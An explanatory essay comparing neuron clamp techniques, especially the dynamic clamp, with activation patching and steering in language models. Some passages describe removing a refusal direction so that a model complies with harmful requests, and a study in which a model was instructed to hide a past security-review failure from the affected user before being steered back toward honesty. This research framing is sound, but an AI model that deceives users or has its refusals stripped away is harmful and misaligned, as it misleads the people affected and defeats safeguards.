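# What closed-loop experiments on neurons teach about causal interventions inside neural networks

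## How researchers intervene on neurons and on neural networks

Neuroscientists and artificial neural network researchers both run intervention experiments, in which they change something inside a working system and observe the effect on its behaviour. A neuroscientist may pass a current into a living cell or silence a group of cells with light. A network researcher overwrites some of the numbers that a language model computes on its way to an answer. Both want to learn what causes the behaviour. Observation alone rarely settles that, since activity that merely accompanies a behaviour can look just like activity that produces it.

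Some of these experiments run in a closed loop, meaning that the equipment measures the system throughout and adjusts the intervention in response. Electrophysiologists, who study the electrical activity of cells, have worked this way since the late 1940s. Since 1993 they have also had the dynamic clamp, a technique that makes a living neuron behave as though it contained an extra electrical component. In the much younger field of interpretability, researchers study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, and they now face problems that electrophysiologists have handled for decades. Altering one part of a system may push it into a state it would never reach by itself, or cause a reaction elsewhere that hides the effect. How much of the older practice applies to neural networks depends on how each kind of experiment works and how closely a living cell resembles a network.

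### Voltage and conductance in a neuron

A neuron maintains a voltage across its outer membrane. At rest, the inside of a typical cell is about 65 to 70 millivolts (mV) below the outside, because the cell pumps ions, which are charged atoms, across the membrane and keeps their concentrations unequal. Ion channels are proteins that form pores in the membrane, and most types let through only certain ions, such as sodium or potassium. Many channels open and close in response to the voltage. Others open when a chemical messenger arrives from another neuron at a synapse, the contact point between two cells. If enough sodium channels open together, the voltage rises sharply and falls back within a millisecond or two. Neurons use this pulse, called an action potential or spike, to signal over distance.

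Two quantities describe what a set of open channels does to the cell. The conductance, g, is how readily the membrane passes a given current, in siemens. The reversal potential, E, is the voltage at which that conductance passes no net current. If V is the membrane voltage, the current flowing into the cell is

I = g × (E − V)

and electrophysiologists call the difference between the two voltages the driving force. Take channels with a conductance of one nanosiemens and a reversal potential of 0 mV. In a cell at −65 mV they carry 65 picoamperes inward; at −30 mV they carry 30; above 0 mV the current runs the other way. The same open channels thus pass a different current at every voltage, and the current in turn moves the voltage.

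### Three ways to clamp a cell

In current clamp, the experimenter passes a current through an electrode, usually a fine glass pipette, and records how the cell's voltage responds. The current is chosen in advance and does not depend on what the cell does. A typical experiment injects a steady current for half a second and counts the spikes.

In voltage clamp, the experimenter chooses a voltage, and an amplifier compares it with the measured one and injects whatever current removes the difference. That current is equal and opposite to the current through the cell's own channels, so recording it shows what the channels are doing. Kenneth Cole and George Marmont devised the method in 1947 on the squid's giant axon, a nerve fibre up to a millimetre thick, and Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley used it for their 1952 account of how sodium and potassium currents produce the spike. *Excitable behaviors*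 (2017) describes it as one of the first scientific uses of the feedback amplifier, and still the fundamental experiment for finding out what a particular channel does in a particular neuron. Voltage was a powerful variable to control because it set the reaction rates of all the relevant processes in the original studies, as *Neuronal Response Clamp* (2010) points out. Holding it constant separated those processes. But a cell under voltage clamp can no longer produce its own voltage changes, including spikes.

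Dynamic clamp addresses limitations of both voltage clamp and current clamp. As Robinson and Kawai (1993) described in *Injection of digitally synthesized synaptic conductance transients*, voltage clamp measures a conductance but cancels the voltage response, while current clamp records the voltage response but not the conductance behind it. In dynamic clamp, the experimenter specifies a conductance, rather than a current or a voltage, as an equation in a computer, and the cell receives the current that such a conductance would pass.

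Suppose the experimenter wants to add a conductance of two nanosiemens with a reversal potential of −75 mV. The amplifier reads the cell's voltage, say −55 mV. The computer subtracts this from the reversal potential to get −20 mV, then multiplies by the conductance to get −40 picoamperes. The amplifier injects that current, which lowers the voltage slightly. At the next reading the voltage is −56 mV, so the computer calculates a current of −38 picoamperes, and the cycle repeats. If the simulated channels open and close with voltage, the computer also updates the conductance in each cycle, using differential equations that describe the opening and closing. The experimenter can also use a negative conductance to subtract current that the cell's own channels pass.

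Each cycle has to be faster than the fastest process in the cell. Robinson and Kawai completed one every 58.8 microseconds, or about 17,000 a second, and the arithmetic took under five microseconds of each cycle. *Unraveling the role of asymmetric excitatory and inhibitory synaptic inputs*, a study of direction-sensitive cells in the retina, simulated two conductances at once and updated them every 25 microseconds. Such speeds no longer require expensive equipment. In *A Dynamic Clamp on Every Rig*, Desai, Gray and Johnston (2017) reached roughly 100,000 cycles a second with parts costing less than $100.

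### Where the dynamic clamp came from

Two groups published digital versions in 1993, apparently independently. Sharp, O'Neil and colleagues (1993) gave the method its name. They worked on neurons from the crab's stomatogastric ganglion, a small cluster of cells that drives the stomach muscles. They first simulated the effect of GABA, a messenger that inhibits neurons, and compared the simulation with real GABA. *The dynamic clamp comes of age* (Prinz, Abbott and Marder, 2004) reproduces the comparison. Real GABA in the bath lowered the cell's voltage and shrank its response to small test pulses of current, because a membrane with more open channels is leakier. The simulated conductance had both effects. A steady injected current could have lowered the voltage but would not have made the membrane leakier. Sharp and colleagues then used simulated synapses to make two neurons with no natural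 connection inhibit each other.

Robinson and Kawai first tested their version on an electronic circuit that stood in for a cell, and the circuit's voltage closely followed the calculated response. They then simulated an inhibitory synapse, with a reversal potential of −60 mV, in cultured rat hippocampal neurons. As they raised the background voltage from −100 to −25 mV, the simulated synapse's effect changed direction, as a real synapse's does, whereas a fixed pulse of current would have pushed the voltage the same way each time.

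Heart researchers used the idea earlier. Prinz and Cudmore (2011), in *Dynamic clamp*, trace it to a circuit that Tan and Joyner used in 1990 to couple two isolated heart cells, and possibly to a 1979 doctoral thesis. They think the technique was invented repeatedly partly because different groups gave it different names, including "coupling clamp", "reactive current clamp" and "electronic pharmacology".

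### Optogenetics, and open and closed loops

The clamps control only a few cells at a time, while optogenetics can control whole populations. Researchers give a chosen type of neuron the gene for a light-sensitive protein, then use light to switch those cells on or off while leaving their neighbours largely unaffected. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) credit optogenetics with mapping circuits for social behaviour and implanting false memories.

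An intervention is open loop if the experimenter fixes it in advance, and closed loop if it changes during the run in response to measurements of the system. Current clamp and preset patterns of light flashes are open loop, while flashes triggered by a live recording are closed loop. Voltage clamp is also closed loop, as *Observing hidden neuronal states in experiments* (2023) notes, because the equipment continually adjusts the current to hold the voltage at its target. Dynamic clamp is closed loop but has no target voltage, so the cell and the simulated conductance together determine the voltage.

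### What there is to change inside a language model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next one. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a series of layers. In LLaVA 1.6, a model that handles images as well as text, the language part has 40 layers and each vector holds 5,120 numbers, according to *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026). Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each token's vector separately. Both add their results to the vector they receive. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts this total into logits, one score for each possible next token.

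The model's activations are the numbers it computes on the way from input to output, and they change with every prompt. Its weights determine how it computes one set of activations from another. The weights come from training and stay fixed during a run.

### Patching an activation

Activation patching means overwriting an activation in one run with its value from a run on another input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". To find out which parts of the model deal with the landmark, the researcher needs a second prompt that differs in the landmark and little else, such as "The Louvre is in". The experiment then goes as follows:

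1. *Clean run.* Run the model on the Colosseum prompt and save its activations.
2. *Corrupted run.* Run it on the Louvre prompt, where it should prefer "Paris".
3. *Patch.* Run the Louvre prompt again, but replace one activation, say the output of the MLP in layer 10, with the value from the clean run. The later layers compute as usual from the altered value.
4. *Metric.* Subtract the logit for "Paris" from the logit for "Rome" in each of the three runs and see how far the patch moved the difference back towards its clean value.
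5. *Sweep.* Repeat for the other layers.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the difference is +4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and +2 after the patch. The patch recovers six of the eight points, or 75 per cent, so the output of that MLP carries much of what separates the two landmarks. The researcher learns nothing from it about the parts that handle English grammar, because both prompts are in English and the patch changes nothing there. The researcher can also copy in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, and look for patches that break the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two directions can pick out different components.

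Ablation is a blunter intervention that removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero, to an average or to a value from another input. Some researchers count ablation as a kind of patching, and a few use the word even more broadly. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes reserving "activation patch" for values taken from a run on another input, which is the narrower and more useful sense.

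### Steering a model

Steering changes a model's activations during a run to shift its behaviour, usually by adding a fixed vector. One widely used method, Contrastive Activation Addition, computes the vector from contrasting examples. To make a model write more joyfully, a researcher could collect pairs of texts, one joyful and one neutral, that differ in little else, then run the model on them and record the residual stream at one layer. The average for the joyful texts minus the average for the neutral ones gives a direction, v. On a new prompt, the program adds αv to the residual stream at that layer for each token the model writes. α sets the strength, and a negative α steers the model away from joy.

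The researcher then has to measure whether steering changed the writing and whether it made the text harder to understand. *From Attribution to Action* (2026) describes a test in which 190 people judged steered text for six emotions at eight strengths. They rated how intense the emotion was and how comprehensible the text was, which matters because strong enough steering garbles the writing. Steering amplified the intended emotions.

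Patching and steering use much the same operation for different purposes. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) makes this point and adds that an intervention meant to test a cause should ideally produce the same effect as one meant to steer. In their basic forms, both are open loop, because the saved activation or the vector is fixed before the altered run begins and nothing that happens during the run changes it.

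### How the two objects differ

A neural network is far easier to experiment on than a brain. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, lists the advantages. A researcher can record every artificial neuron without noise, on as many inputs as desired, and return later to find the same neurons unchanged, whereas an electrode cannot stay in place forever. The researcher can also read every connection and its strength. Colleagues elsewhere can study the identical network, which is impossible with brains because no two have the same neurons. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) describes a network as a complete causal graph that fully explains how any valid input becomes an output. These advantages depend on having the network's weights, and Ku and colleagues note that for many leading systems, only the companies that built them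 have the weights.

Researchers can overwrite an activation with a line or two of code, and reaching it disturbs nothing else in the network, whereas an electrode has to enter the cell. Prinz and Cudmore explain that the electrode's current acts mainly on the membrane near its tip. The current also reproduces the electrical effect of an ion channel without the chemical signals that may go with it. The cell keeps changing while the computer calculates, but a program can pause a network between two layers for as long as necessary. Because synapses weaken and strengthen with use, the cell may also respond differently by the end of the session, while running a network leaves its weights unchanged.

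Feedback also works differently in neurons and language models. Current injected into a neuron changes the voltage where the electrode measures it, so a simulated conductance needs constant updating. Within a single pass through a language model, earlier layers affect later ones, so a patch in layer 10 cannot change what layer 9 has computed. The patch can affect earlier layers only after the model generates a token that becomes part of its input.

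The word "neuron" is slightly misleading in a neural network, where it usually means one number rather than a living cell with many interacting conductances. The science historian Matthew Cobb goes further in Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), saying that nervous systems "aren't wired up like that at all".

### Who has compared the two fields

Olah's essay describes optogenetics as neuroscience's counterpart to ablating a network's neurons or setting them to chosen values. Ku and colleagues draw a similar parallel between optogenetics and activation patching, presenting both as ways to get from correlation to cause, but they discuss it in only a few paragraphs and do not compare the procedures step by step.

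In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that both neuroscience and interpretability research have confused showing that a part matters with showing what it does. In one comparison, they pair songbirds, which lose their song when researchers suddenly silence a brain region but recover it after permanent damage to the same region, with language models whose later layers partly make up for an ablated attention head. A more pessimistic essay in The Transmitter's *Trading places* warns that silencing or stimulating a part, in a brain or a network, can lead researchers to credit it with a function it does not have. It adds that in the worst case, the number of interventions needed to fully explain a circuit grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Researchers would face this problem even with complete access to a network.

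Other researchers have borrowed the lesion itself from neuroscience. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* describes damaging LLaVA's language layers while leaving its vision component intact, to imitate patients who recognise an object but cannot name it. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) uses a similar method, adding random noise to the weights because this degrades a model gradually, while zeroing activations tends to make it collapse.

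These comparisons draw mostly on neuroscience that uses lesions, silencing and optogenetics. The dynamic clamp has had little part in them, so a case for its relevance to patching and steering has to rest largely on inference from how the procedures work. The technique did appear at the 1992 meeting of NIPS (now NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences), where *Hybrid Circuits of Interacting Computer Model and Biological Neurons*, by Renaud-LeMasson, Marder and colleagues, described connecting simulated neurons to living ones in real time.

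## Choosing between a fixed push, a fixed value and a state-dependent response

Current clamp and steering push a system by an amount fixed in advance, voltage clamp and patching force it to a chosen value, and dynamic clamp pushes a cell by an amount that depends on its voltage at that moment. One formula covers all of these techniques, though researchers usually learn them separately. It also shows how much of the natural difference between cells, or between prompts, remains after each intervention.

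### One formula for the cell

Take a passive cell, meaning one whose channels do not respond to voltage. It has a leak, which is a constant conductance g_L with a reversal potential E_L, and with nothing else acting on it the voltage rests at E_L. The experimenter now adds a conductance g with reversal potential E. The voltage moves until the two currents cancel:

g_L × (E_L − V) + g × (E − V) = 0

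Solving for V gives

V = (g_L × E_L + g × E) / (g_L + g)

so the voltage settles at an average of the two reversal potentials, weighted by their conductances.

Suppose the leak is 10 nanosiemens and the cell rests at −65 mV. Adding a conductance of 10 nanosiemens with a reversal potential of −75 mV brings the voltage halfway there, to −70 mV. Adding 990 nanosiemens instead brings it to −74.9 mV. The leak then has almost no influence, and the cell is effectively under voltage clamp.

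A constant current lies at the other extreme. The added conductance approximates one with g at 0.01 nanosiemens and the reversal potential E at −10,000 mV, a value no real ion channel has, so that g × E is −100 picoamperes. V is then so far from E that ordinary changes in voltage barely alter the distance between them, and the current stays between −99 and −100 picoamperes. The voltage again settles at about −75 mV.

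The constant current and the 990-nanosiemens conductance bring the cell to nearly the same voltage, but the cell then responds very differently to further input. If another neuron sends in 50 picoamperes, the voltage rises by 5 mV under the constant current and by 0.05 mV with the 990-nanosiemens conductance. With the 10-nanosiemens conductance it rises by 2.5 mV, half the normal response. Sharp and colleagues saw this kind of reduction with both real and simulated GABA. Prinz and colleagues remark that such experiments are interesting because the added conductances interact with existing ones, an effect that a constant current leaves out.

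The result can also take a more compact form:

V = E_L + k × (E − E_L), where k = g / (g_L + g)

Here k is the fraction of the distance to E that the voltage covers. It is close to 0 for a constant current and close to 1 for a voltage clamp.

### The same formula along a direction in a network

A parallel formula works for neural networks. It is an original derivation by analogy with the cell, not a result from the interpretability literature. Let x be an activation vector and r a direction of length one. Multiplying the two entry by entry and adding up the products gives the projection, r·x, a single number for how far the activation extends along r. The intervention is

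x′ = x + k(E − r·x)r

where E is now a target projection. The new projection is (1 − k)(r·x) + kE, and the part of the activation at right angles to r does not change. With k = 1, E replaces the old projection entirely. With a tiny k and an E so large that k × E comes to 4, the old projection survives almost intact and the intervention simply adds 4.

Three prompts with projections of −2, 0 and 6 show the difference:

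| Original projection | Add 4 | Move halfway to 4 (k = 0.5) | Overwrite with 4 (k = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 0 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 | 10 | 5 | 4 |

The lowest and highest prompts start 8 apart. Addition keeps them 8 apart, moving halfway to the target reduces the gap to 4, and overwriting reduces it to 0. Addition also raises the highest prompt to 10, although it was already above the target, while the other two methods lower it.

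The analogy has limits, because an experimenter controls g, whereas a network researcher sets k directly. In a neuron, k also depends on the cell's leak, so the same conductance moves a leakier cell less. A neuron also has a single voltage at the electrode, while an activation with thousands of entries has countless possible directions, and the formula does not determine which of them matters. One direction is also not always enough, and *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) extends both addition and removal to several directions, treating the usual single direction as a special case.

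Published methods fit the formula. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) uses the direction that separates a model's activations on harmful prompts from those on harmless ones. To make the model refuse a harmless request, the method adds a vector along this direction at one layer, for every token. To make the model comply with a harmful request, it uses directional ablation, which subtracts the activation's component along the direction. This is the formula with k = 1 and E = 0. The ablation acts on every token at every layer, so the direction can never reappear in the residual stream. This is closer to voltage clamp than a patch at one layer is, because an amplifier holds the voltage throughout the experiment, while later layers can add to the value a patch sets.

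A researcher who overwrites a projection has to choose the value E as carefully as an electrophysiologist chooses a holding voltage. Directional ablation treats zero as the natural baseline, but forcing a resting neuron to 0 mV would raise its voltage by about 65 mV and open many of its channels. Heimersheim and Nanda likewise point out that zero has no special meaning for an activation. According to *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024), steering methods that assume a baseline of zero can make a model produce nonsense in cases where a method that allows for another baseline steers it successfully.

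*Angular Steering* (2025) also unifies addition and ablation, but as rotations. If the activation's length stays fixed, addition rotates it by less than 180 degrees, and ablation leaves it at 90 degrees to the chosen direction. Many models rescale their activations between layers, though the paper notes that this stabilises their length without fixing it exactly. The conductance formula is less suited to questions about length, but it shows directly how much of the original projection remains.

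### A comparison in heart cells

Electrophysiologists have tried both a fixed push and a state-dependent response to correct the resting voltage of heart muscle cells grown from human stem cells. These cells have little or none of a potassium current called IK1, which in an adult heart holds the voltage near −85 mV between beats. Without enough of it, the cells rest at too high a voltage and beat by themselves. The high voltage also disables many of the sodium channels that start each action potential, so experiments on those channels can give misleading results.

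An experimenter can lower the voltage with a constant outward current, or use dynamic clamp to supply the missing one. Verkerk and Wilders (2023), in *Injection of IK1 through dynamic clamp can make all the difference*, compute the synthetic current as

IK1 = 0.25955 × (V + 86.9) / (1 + exp(0.093633 × (V + 72)))

with V in millivolts. The result is in picoamperes per picofarad (pA/pF), which adjusts for the size of the cell. In this equation, positive current flows out of the cell and lowers its voltage. The top line is the familiar conductance formula with a reversal potential of −86.9 mV. The bottom line grows steeply with voltage, so the conductance shuts down during the action potential, a property known as rectification. The equation gives these values, shown beside a constant current of 1.2 pA/pF:

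| Voltage | Synthetic IK1 (pA/pF) | Constant current (pA/pF) |
|---|---|---|
| −100 mV | −3.2 | 1.2 |
| −80 mV | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| −60 mV | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 0 mV | 0.03 | 1.2 |

At −80 mV the two currents are equal, so an experimenter looking only at the resting cell could not tell them apart. A heart cell's action potential can last well over a tenth of a second, most of it at a high voltage. The constant current pulls the voltage down that whole time, while the synthetic IK1 almost disappears. Below −86.9 mV the synthetic current reverses and raises the voltage, but the constant current has no reversal potential, so it keeps pushing the voltage lower.

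Both problems appear in computer simulations by Verkerk, Veerman and colleagues (2017), in *Patch-Clamp Recording from Human Induced Pluripotent Stem Cell-Derived Cardiomyocytes*. They used simulations because real stem-cell-derived cells vary so much that the results might have been ambiguous. A constant current of 1.2 pA/pF held a simulated ventricular cell near −80 mV at rest, and an atrial cell needed 1.5 pA/pF. But when the cells received a stimulus every second, their voltages fell to −100 and −107 mV between beats because they did not have time to return to rest. Their action potentials also became much shorter.

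Living cells gave a similar result. Verkerk, Marchal and colleagues (2021), in *Patch-Clamp Recordings of Action Potentials From Human Atrial Myocytes*, found that 43 of 58 cells from the hearts of eight patients rested at too high a voltage to fire normally. In 30 of these they tried three injections: a constant current, an IK1 with strong rectification and an IK1 with moderate rectification. They adjusted each one until the cell rested at −80 mV, where all three passed nearly the same current, between 0.71 and 0.73 pA/pF on average. Even so, action potentials were shortest with the constant current and longest with the strongly rectifying IK1. With moderate rectification, the time an action potential took to subside by 90 per cent was closest to that in the 15 healthy cells. The cells responded to every drug under all three injections, but the size of some effects depended on which injection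 was used.

A state-dependent current can also be wrong for a cell, either in its equation or in its strength. Verkerk and Wilders cite a study in which a synthetic IK1, at half the peak they usually use, left 17 of 53 cells with an abnormal action potential or too high a resting voltage.

In their own recordings, cells stimulated once a second averaged −66.8 mV between beats without the synthetic current and −82.1 mV with it. The current also made action potentials rise almost three times as fast, because more sodium channels were available. Injecting it revealed an effect of a mutation in the heart's main sodium channel gene. Action potentials in control and mutant cells had almost the same height without the current, at 96.7 and 95.9 mV, but clearly different heights with it, at 117.3 and 125.5 mV. This difference fits earlier voltage-clamp evidence that the mutant channels let some sodium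 through late in the action potential.

One of their simulations illustrates the averaging formula. They ran a model cell first with its natural IK1 and then with half of it. The action potentials started from voltages 7.8 mV apart, and the sodium current was 57 per cent smaller in the second run even though the sodium channels were identical. With the synthetic IK1 added to both versions of the cell, the starting voltages came within 0.2 mV of each other and the sodium currents matched. The added conductance shrank the difference between the two versions, just as moving halfway to the target shrinks the difference between prompts. This was useful here because the difference was unwanted, but in an experiment on IK1 itself, the same injection would have hidden the result.

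### State-dependent steering in language models

The closest counterpart in language models is a comparison by Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They gave Llama-3.3-70B standing instructions to hide a past failure, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, from the user it had affected. They then tried to restore honesty by steering along a direction that separates the model's honest answers from its dishonest ones. They tested three methods:

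- *Fixed addition* adds the same vector to every token.
- *Steering to a target* compares each token's projection with a boundary between honest and dishonest activations. If the projection is below the boundary, the method overwrites it with a value typical of honest answers. Otherwise it leaves the token alone.
- *Steering to a mirror image* also acts only below the boundary. It adds a correction proportional to the token's distance from the boundary, and at standard strength this reflects the token to the same distance on the other side.

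In the formula, the second method has k = 1 below the boundary and k = 0 above it. The mirror method has E at the boundary and k = 2 below it, which no conductance could achieve in a passive cell, where k is always below 1. With the boundary at 1, the projections −2, 0 and 6 from the earlier example become 4, 2 and 6. The token that started furthest on the dishonest side, at −2, ends up further on the honest side than the one that started near the boundary, at 0.

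All three methods raised honesty to between about 62 and 77 out of 100, as scored by another language model, and the text stayed fluent. As in the heart cells, interventions that did similarly well on the intended measure had different side effects. Fixed addition lowered the model's scores on all three general ability tests and led to the most repetition over long conversations. Small changes in its strength or layer also made it much worse. The mirror method preserved the model's abilities best and led to the least repetition.

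Steering to a target failed notably in one case, honesty in Llama, where it damaged general ability. Activations on neutral prompts fell below or close to the boundary, so the method overwrote tokens unrelated to honesty. A rectifying current that switched on at the wrong voltage would cause similar trouble in a cell.

The experiment doesn't show why the two newer methods do less harm than fixed addition. Both leave many tokens unchanged, and both adjust the size of the push to the token. Testing a fixed push that acts only below the boundary would separate these two explanations. If it did as well as the newer methods, the benefit would come mostly from selecting tokens rather than from the proportional response.

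*The Assistant Axis* (2026) uses an even simpler, one-sided method to keep chatbots in character. It identifies a direction v that separates a model's usual assistant persona from other roles and sets a minimum projection, τ. The method, called activation capping, raises any projection v·h below τ to τ and leaves the rest unchanged. With τ = 4, the example projections become 4, 4 and 6. Like the synthetic IK1, capping acts strongly in one range and hardly or not at all in another, but IK1 fades gradually and can push the voltage in either direction. Capping a single layer did not produce useful effects. The best results came from capping 8 neighbouring layers in one model and 16 in another, probably because uncapped layers can add to the residual stream along the same direction and undo the change. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) takes state dependence further by using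 proportional-integral-derivative control, which engineers use in industrial equipment.

### The question each form answers

The choice depends on what the experimenter wants to know.

| Form | In the formula | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed push | Tiny k, very distant E | Does a shift of this size change the behaviour, with natural differences still in place? |
| Fixed value | k = 1 | Does the behaviour depend on variation in this quantity, and what happens at the chosen value? |
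| State-dependent response | Intermediate k, or a k that changes with the state | How would the system behave if it contained a component that followed this rule? |

To learn how a heart cell would beat with a normal IK1, an experimenter has to inject a current that varies with the cell's voltage as the real IK1 would, which neither current clamp nor voltage clamp does.

In language models, the first two questions roughly match the distinction between sufficient and necessary causes. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* describes adding a direction as a test of whether it is sufficient to induce a behaviour, and directional ablation as evidence on whether the behaviour needs it. Heimersheim and Nanda make the same distinction for patching. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests what is sufficient to restore a behaviour, while copying corrupted activations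 into a clean run tests what is necessary to maintain it.

A component can pass one test and fail the other. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a component C that produces the right output only if A and B both supply the right input. Restoring A alone doesn't fix the output, because B is still wrong, but corrupting A alone breaks it. Someone who ran only the restoration experiment would conclude that A did not matter. A positive result from adding a vector is established only for the strengths and prompts tested, and the same vector can affect some prompts far more than others.

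The third question is less familiar in interpretability. Herbster and colleagues and *The Assistant Axis* use state-dependent steering mainly to improve a model's behaviour, so they need only a target and a threshold. Studying what a component contributes, as the heart researchers did, would also require a hypothesis about how that component's output varies with its input.

### Exact and approximate interventions

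Theorists of causation distinguish hard interventions, which fix a variable at a single value, from soft ones, which replace the mechanism that sets the variable but may leave it responding to its usual causes. *Causal Abstraction with Soft Interventions* (2022) argues that hard interventions cannot represent every change to a real system's mechanisms, and *Causal Abstraction* allows both kinds. In the conductance formula, k = 1 is a hard intervention on the projection. Any smaller k gives a soft intervention, because a fraction 1 − k of the original projection remains.

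Overwriting an activation is a hard intervention. Saccomano, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Inference Approach of Monosynapses from Spike Trains*, describe intervening on a simulated system as resetting a variable before any function that uses it runs. A program that patches layer 10 does this, and nothing earlier in the run can influence the new value.

Stimulating a neuron rarely overrides its other inputs. The injected current adds to them, so they still help determine when the neuron spikes. Saccomano and colleagues tested how much this matters by simulating two unconnected neurons that tended to spike together because they shared an input. They then stimulated one neuron strongly enough to raise its firing rate by about 470 per cent. The two neurons' spikes remained strongly correlated, which would not have happened if the stimulation alone had determined when the stimulated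 neuron spiked. An experimenter who assumed that it had could have wrongly concluded that one neuron was driving the other.

The result was much the same for a simulated injected current and for simulated light acting on a detailed model of a light-sensitive channel, and changing the roughness or speed of the stimulus made hardly any difference. Such a channel is a conductance with a reversal potential, so optogenetic stimulation is a state-dependent response, and the cell's other inputs continue to affect its voltage. The simulated neurons were much simpler than living ones, so the size of the problem in a real brain is uncertain. Voltage clamp comes closer to a hard intervention, but only by stopping the cell from spiking.

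Adding a steering vector has the same weakness as injecting current. The program adds the vector exactly, but the resulting projection still varies with the prompt, so it remains correlated with other features of the prompt. Overwriting the projection with a fixed value removes that correlation, but gives exact control over the projection only. The chosen direction may mix several concepts, and the model may also carry the same information in other directions, so control over honesty or refusal can still be imprecise.

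## Choosing the conditions under which to intervene

The same intervention can have a large effect in one context, almost none in another and the opposite effect in a third. For a small intervention, the change in output is roughly the intervention's size multiplied by the slope of the system's response (the change in output per unit of input). That slope depends on what else is happening in the system. Researchers in both fields therefore have to choose the conditions and size of an intervention, and judge how far the result extends beyond the cells or prompts they tested.

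### Restoring a neuron's usual input

Electrophysiologists often record from brain slices, thin sheets of living tissue in which cells are easy to see and reach. But slices are relatively silent, as Prinz and colleagues explain in their review of the dynamic clamp. A neuron in a slice receives far less input from other neurons than it would in an intact brain.

Chance, Abbott and Reyes (2002), in *Gain Modulation from Background Synaptic Input*, used the dynamic clamp to restore that input to neurons from the part of the rat's cortex that processes touch. Their computer generated random excitatory pulses at 7,000 a second and inhibitory ones at 3,000 a second to represent the combined activity of many neurons. Each pulse briefly added a conductance. Together the pulses made the membrane much leakier and made the voltage fluctuate by a few millivolts, in line with measurements from living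 animals. Excitation and inhibition roughly cancelled, so the experimenters could increase the whole background without changing the average voltage much.

They then injected steady currents of different sizes and counted spikes, first with no background and then with the normal, doubled and tripled rates. The slopes for two of the neurons, in spikes per second for each extra nanoampere, were:

| Background input | Neuron A | Neuron B |
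|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8 | 34.4 |
| Normal | 22.5 | 25.2 |
| Double | 14.3 | 17.5 |
| Triple | 10.8 | 12.7 |

In neuron A, an extra nanoampere of current added about 29 spikes a second in the silent slice and 11 under the triple background. Of the 18 neurons tested, 15 became consistently less sensitive as the background increased.

The background adds both conductance and noise, and it was not obvious which one changed the slope. Many researchers assumed it was the conductance, because a leakier membrane responds less to current. A simple model of a neuron shows why this is wrong. At high rates, its firing rate is approximately proportional to

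(A + IR) / RC = A / RC + I / C

where I is the injected current, R the membrane's resistance, C its capacity to store charge and A a constant. A leakier membrane has a lower R, but R appears only in the first term, which does not contain I. Extra conductance therefore shifts the whole curve sideways and leaves its slope alone. Chance and colleagues confirmed this in eight neurons by adding a constant conductance of 32 nanosiemens without noise.

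In six other tests they added noise without changing the average conductance. The noise made the neurons fire more, mostly at low rates. A slowly firing neuron spends much of its time just below the voltage at which it spikes, so a random fluctuation can make it spike early. A rapidly firing neuron passes through that range too quickly for fluctuations to matter much. Raising the low end of the curve more than the high end flattens it. With the full background, the sideways shifts from noise and conductance largely cancelled, leaving a lower slope. Prinz and colleagues note that injected current alone could not have produced this result, because it depends on the change in conductance.

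A second dynamic-clamp study, *Synaptic background noise controls the input/output characteristic* (2003), also concluded that background activity can change how individual cortical neurons turn input into output. *Simulating in vivo-like Synaptic Input Patterns in Multicompartmental Models* warns that only some of the drug effects seen in slices are likely to hold when a neuron receives its natural input.

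Short prompts are a plausible counterpart to brain slices, though this is an inference. Researchers like to patch single sentences because they are easy to match in pairs. A chatbot in use, however, answers after standing instructions, earlier turns of conversation and perhaps several documents, any of which could change the effect of a patch. Network researchers can supply this missing context by running the model on real conversations, which is easier than what electrophysiologists had to do, which was to simulate the missing input from estimates of its rate and strength.

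### When similar circuits respond differently

The effect of a change also depends on which parts of the circuit it reaches. Prinz and colleagues mention a dynamic-clamp study of neuromodulators, chemicals that alter how neurons respond to their other inputs. Six neuromodulators activate the same current in the crab's stomatogastric ganglion, yet two of them, proctolin and CCAP, produce measurably different rhythms. Proctolin acts on five types of neuron, but CCAP acts on only two of them. The experimenters bathed the ganglion in CCAP and used the dynamic clamp to add the current to two of the three types that only proctolin reaches. The rhythm became statistically similar to the one under proctolin, so most of the difference came from where the current acted.

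A steering vector likewise has a location as well as a direction. Adding the same vector at a different layer, or to different tokens, is a separate intervention and may have a different result. Interpretability researchers can also use a test from the crab study. If they think two interventions differ only in where they act, adding the missing locations to one should reproduce the effect of the other.

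Circuits with the same wiring diagram and the same behaviour can still differ in the strengths of their synapses and the properties of their neurons. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, varied both in 20,250,000 simulated versions of the three-neuron circuit behind one of the lobster's stomach rhythms. About 20 per cent produced the right sequence of bursts. Prinz and colleagues then required 15 features of the rhythm, such as its period and the length of each burst, to fall within the range recorded from 99 lobsters, and 452,516 versions, or 2.2 per cent, passed. Most synapses in these versions could take any strength from zero to the maximum tested, but one exceeded 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1 per cent of them.

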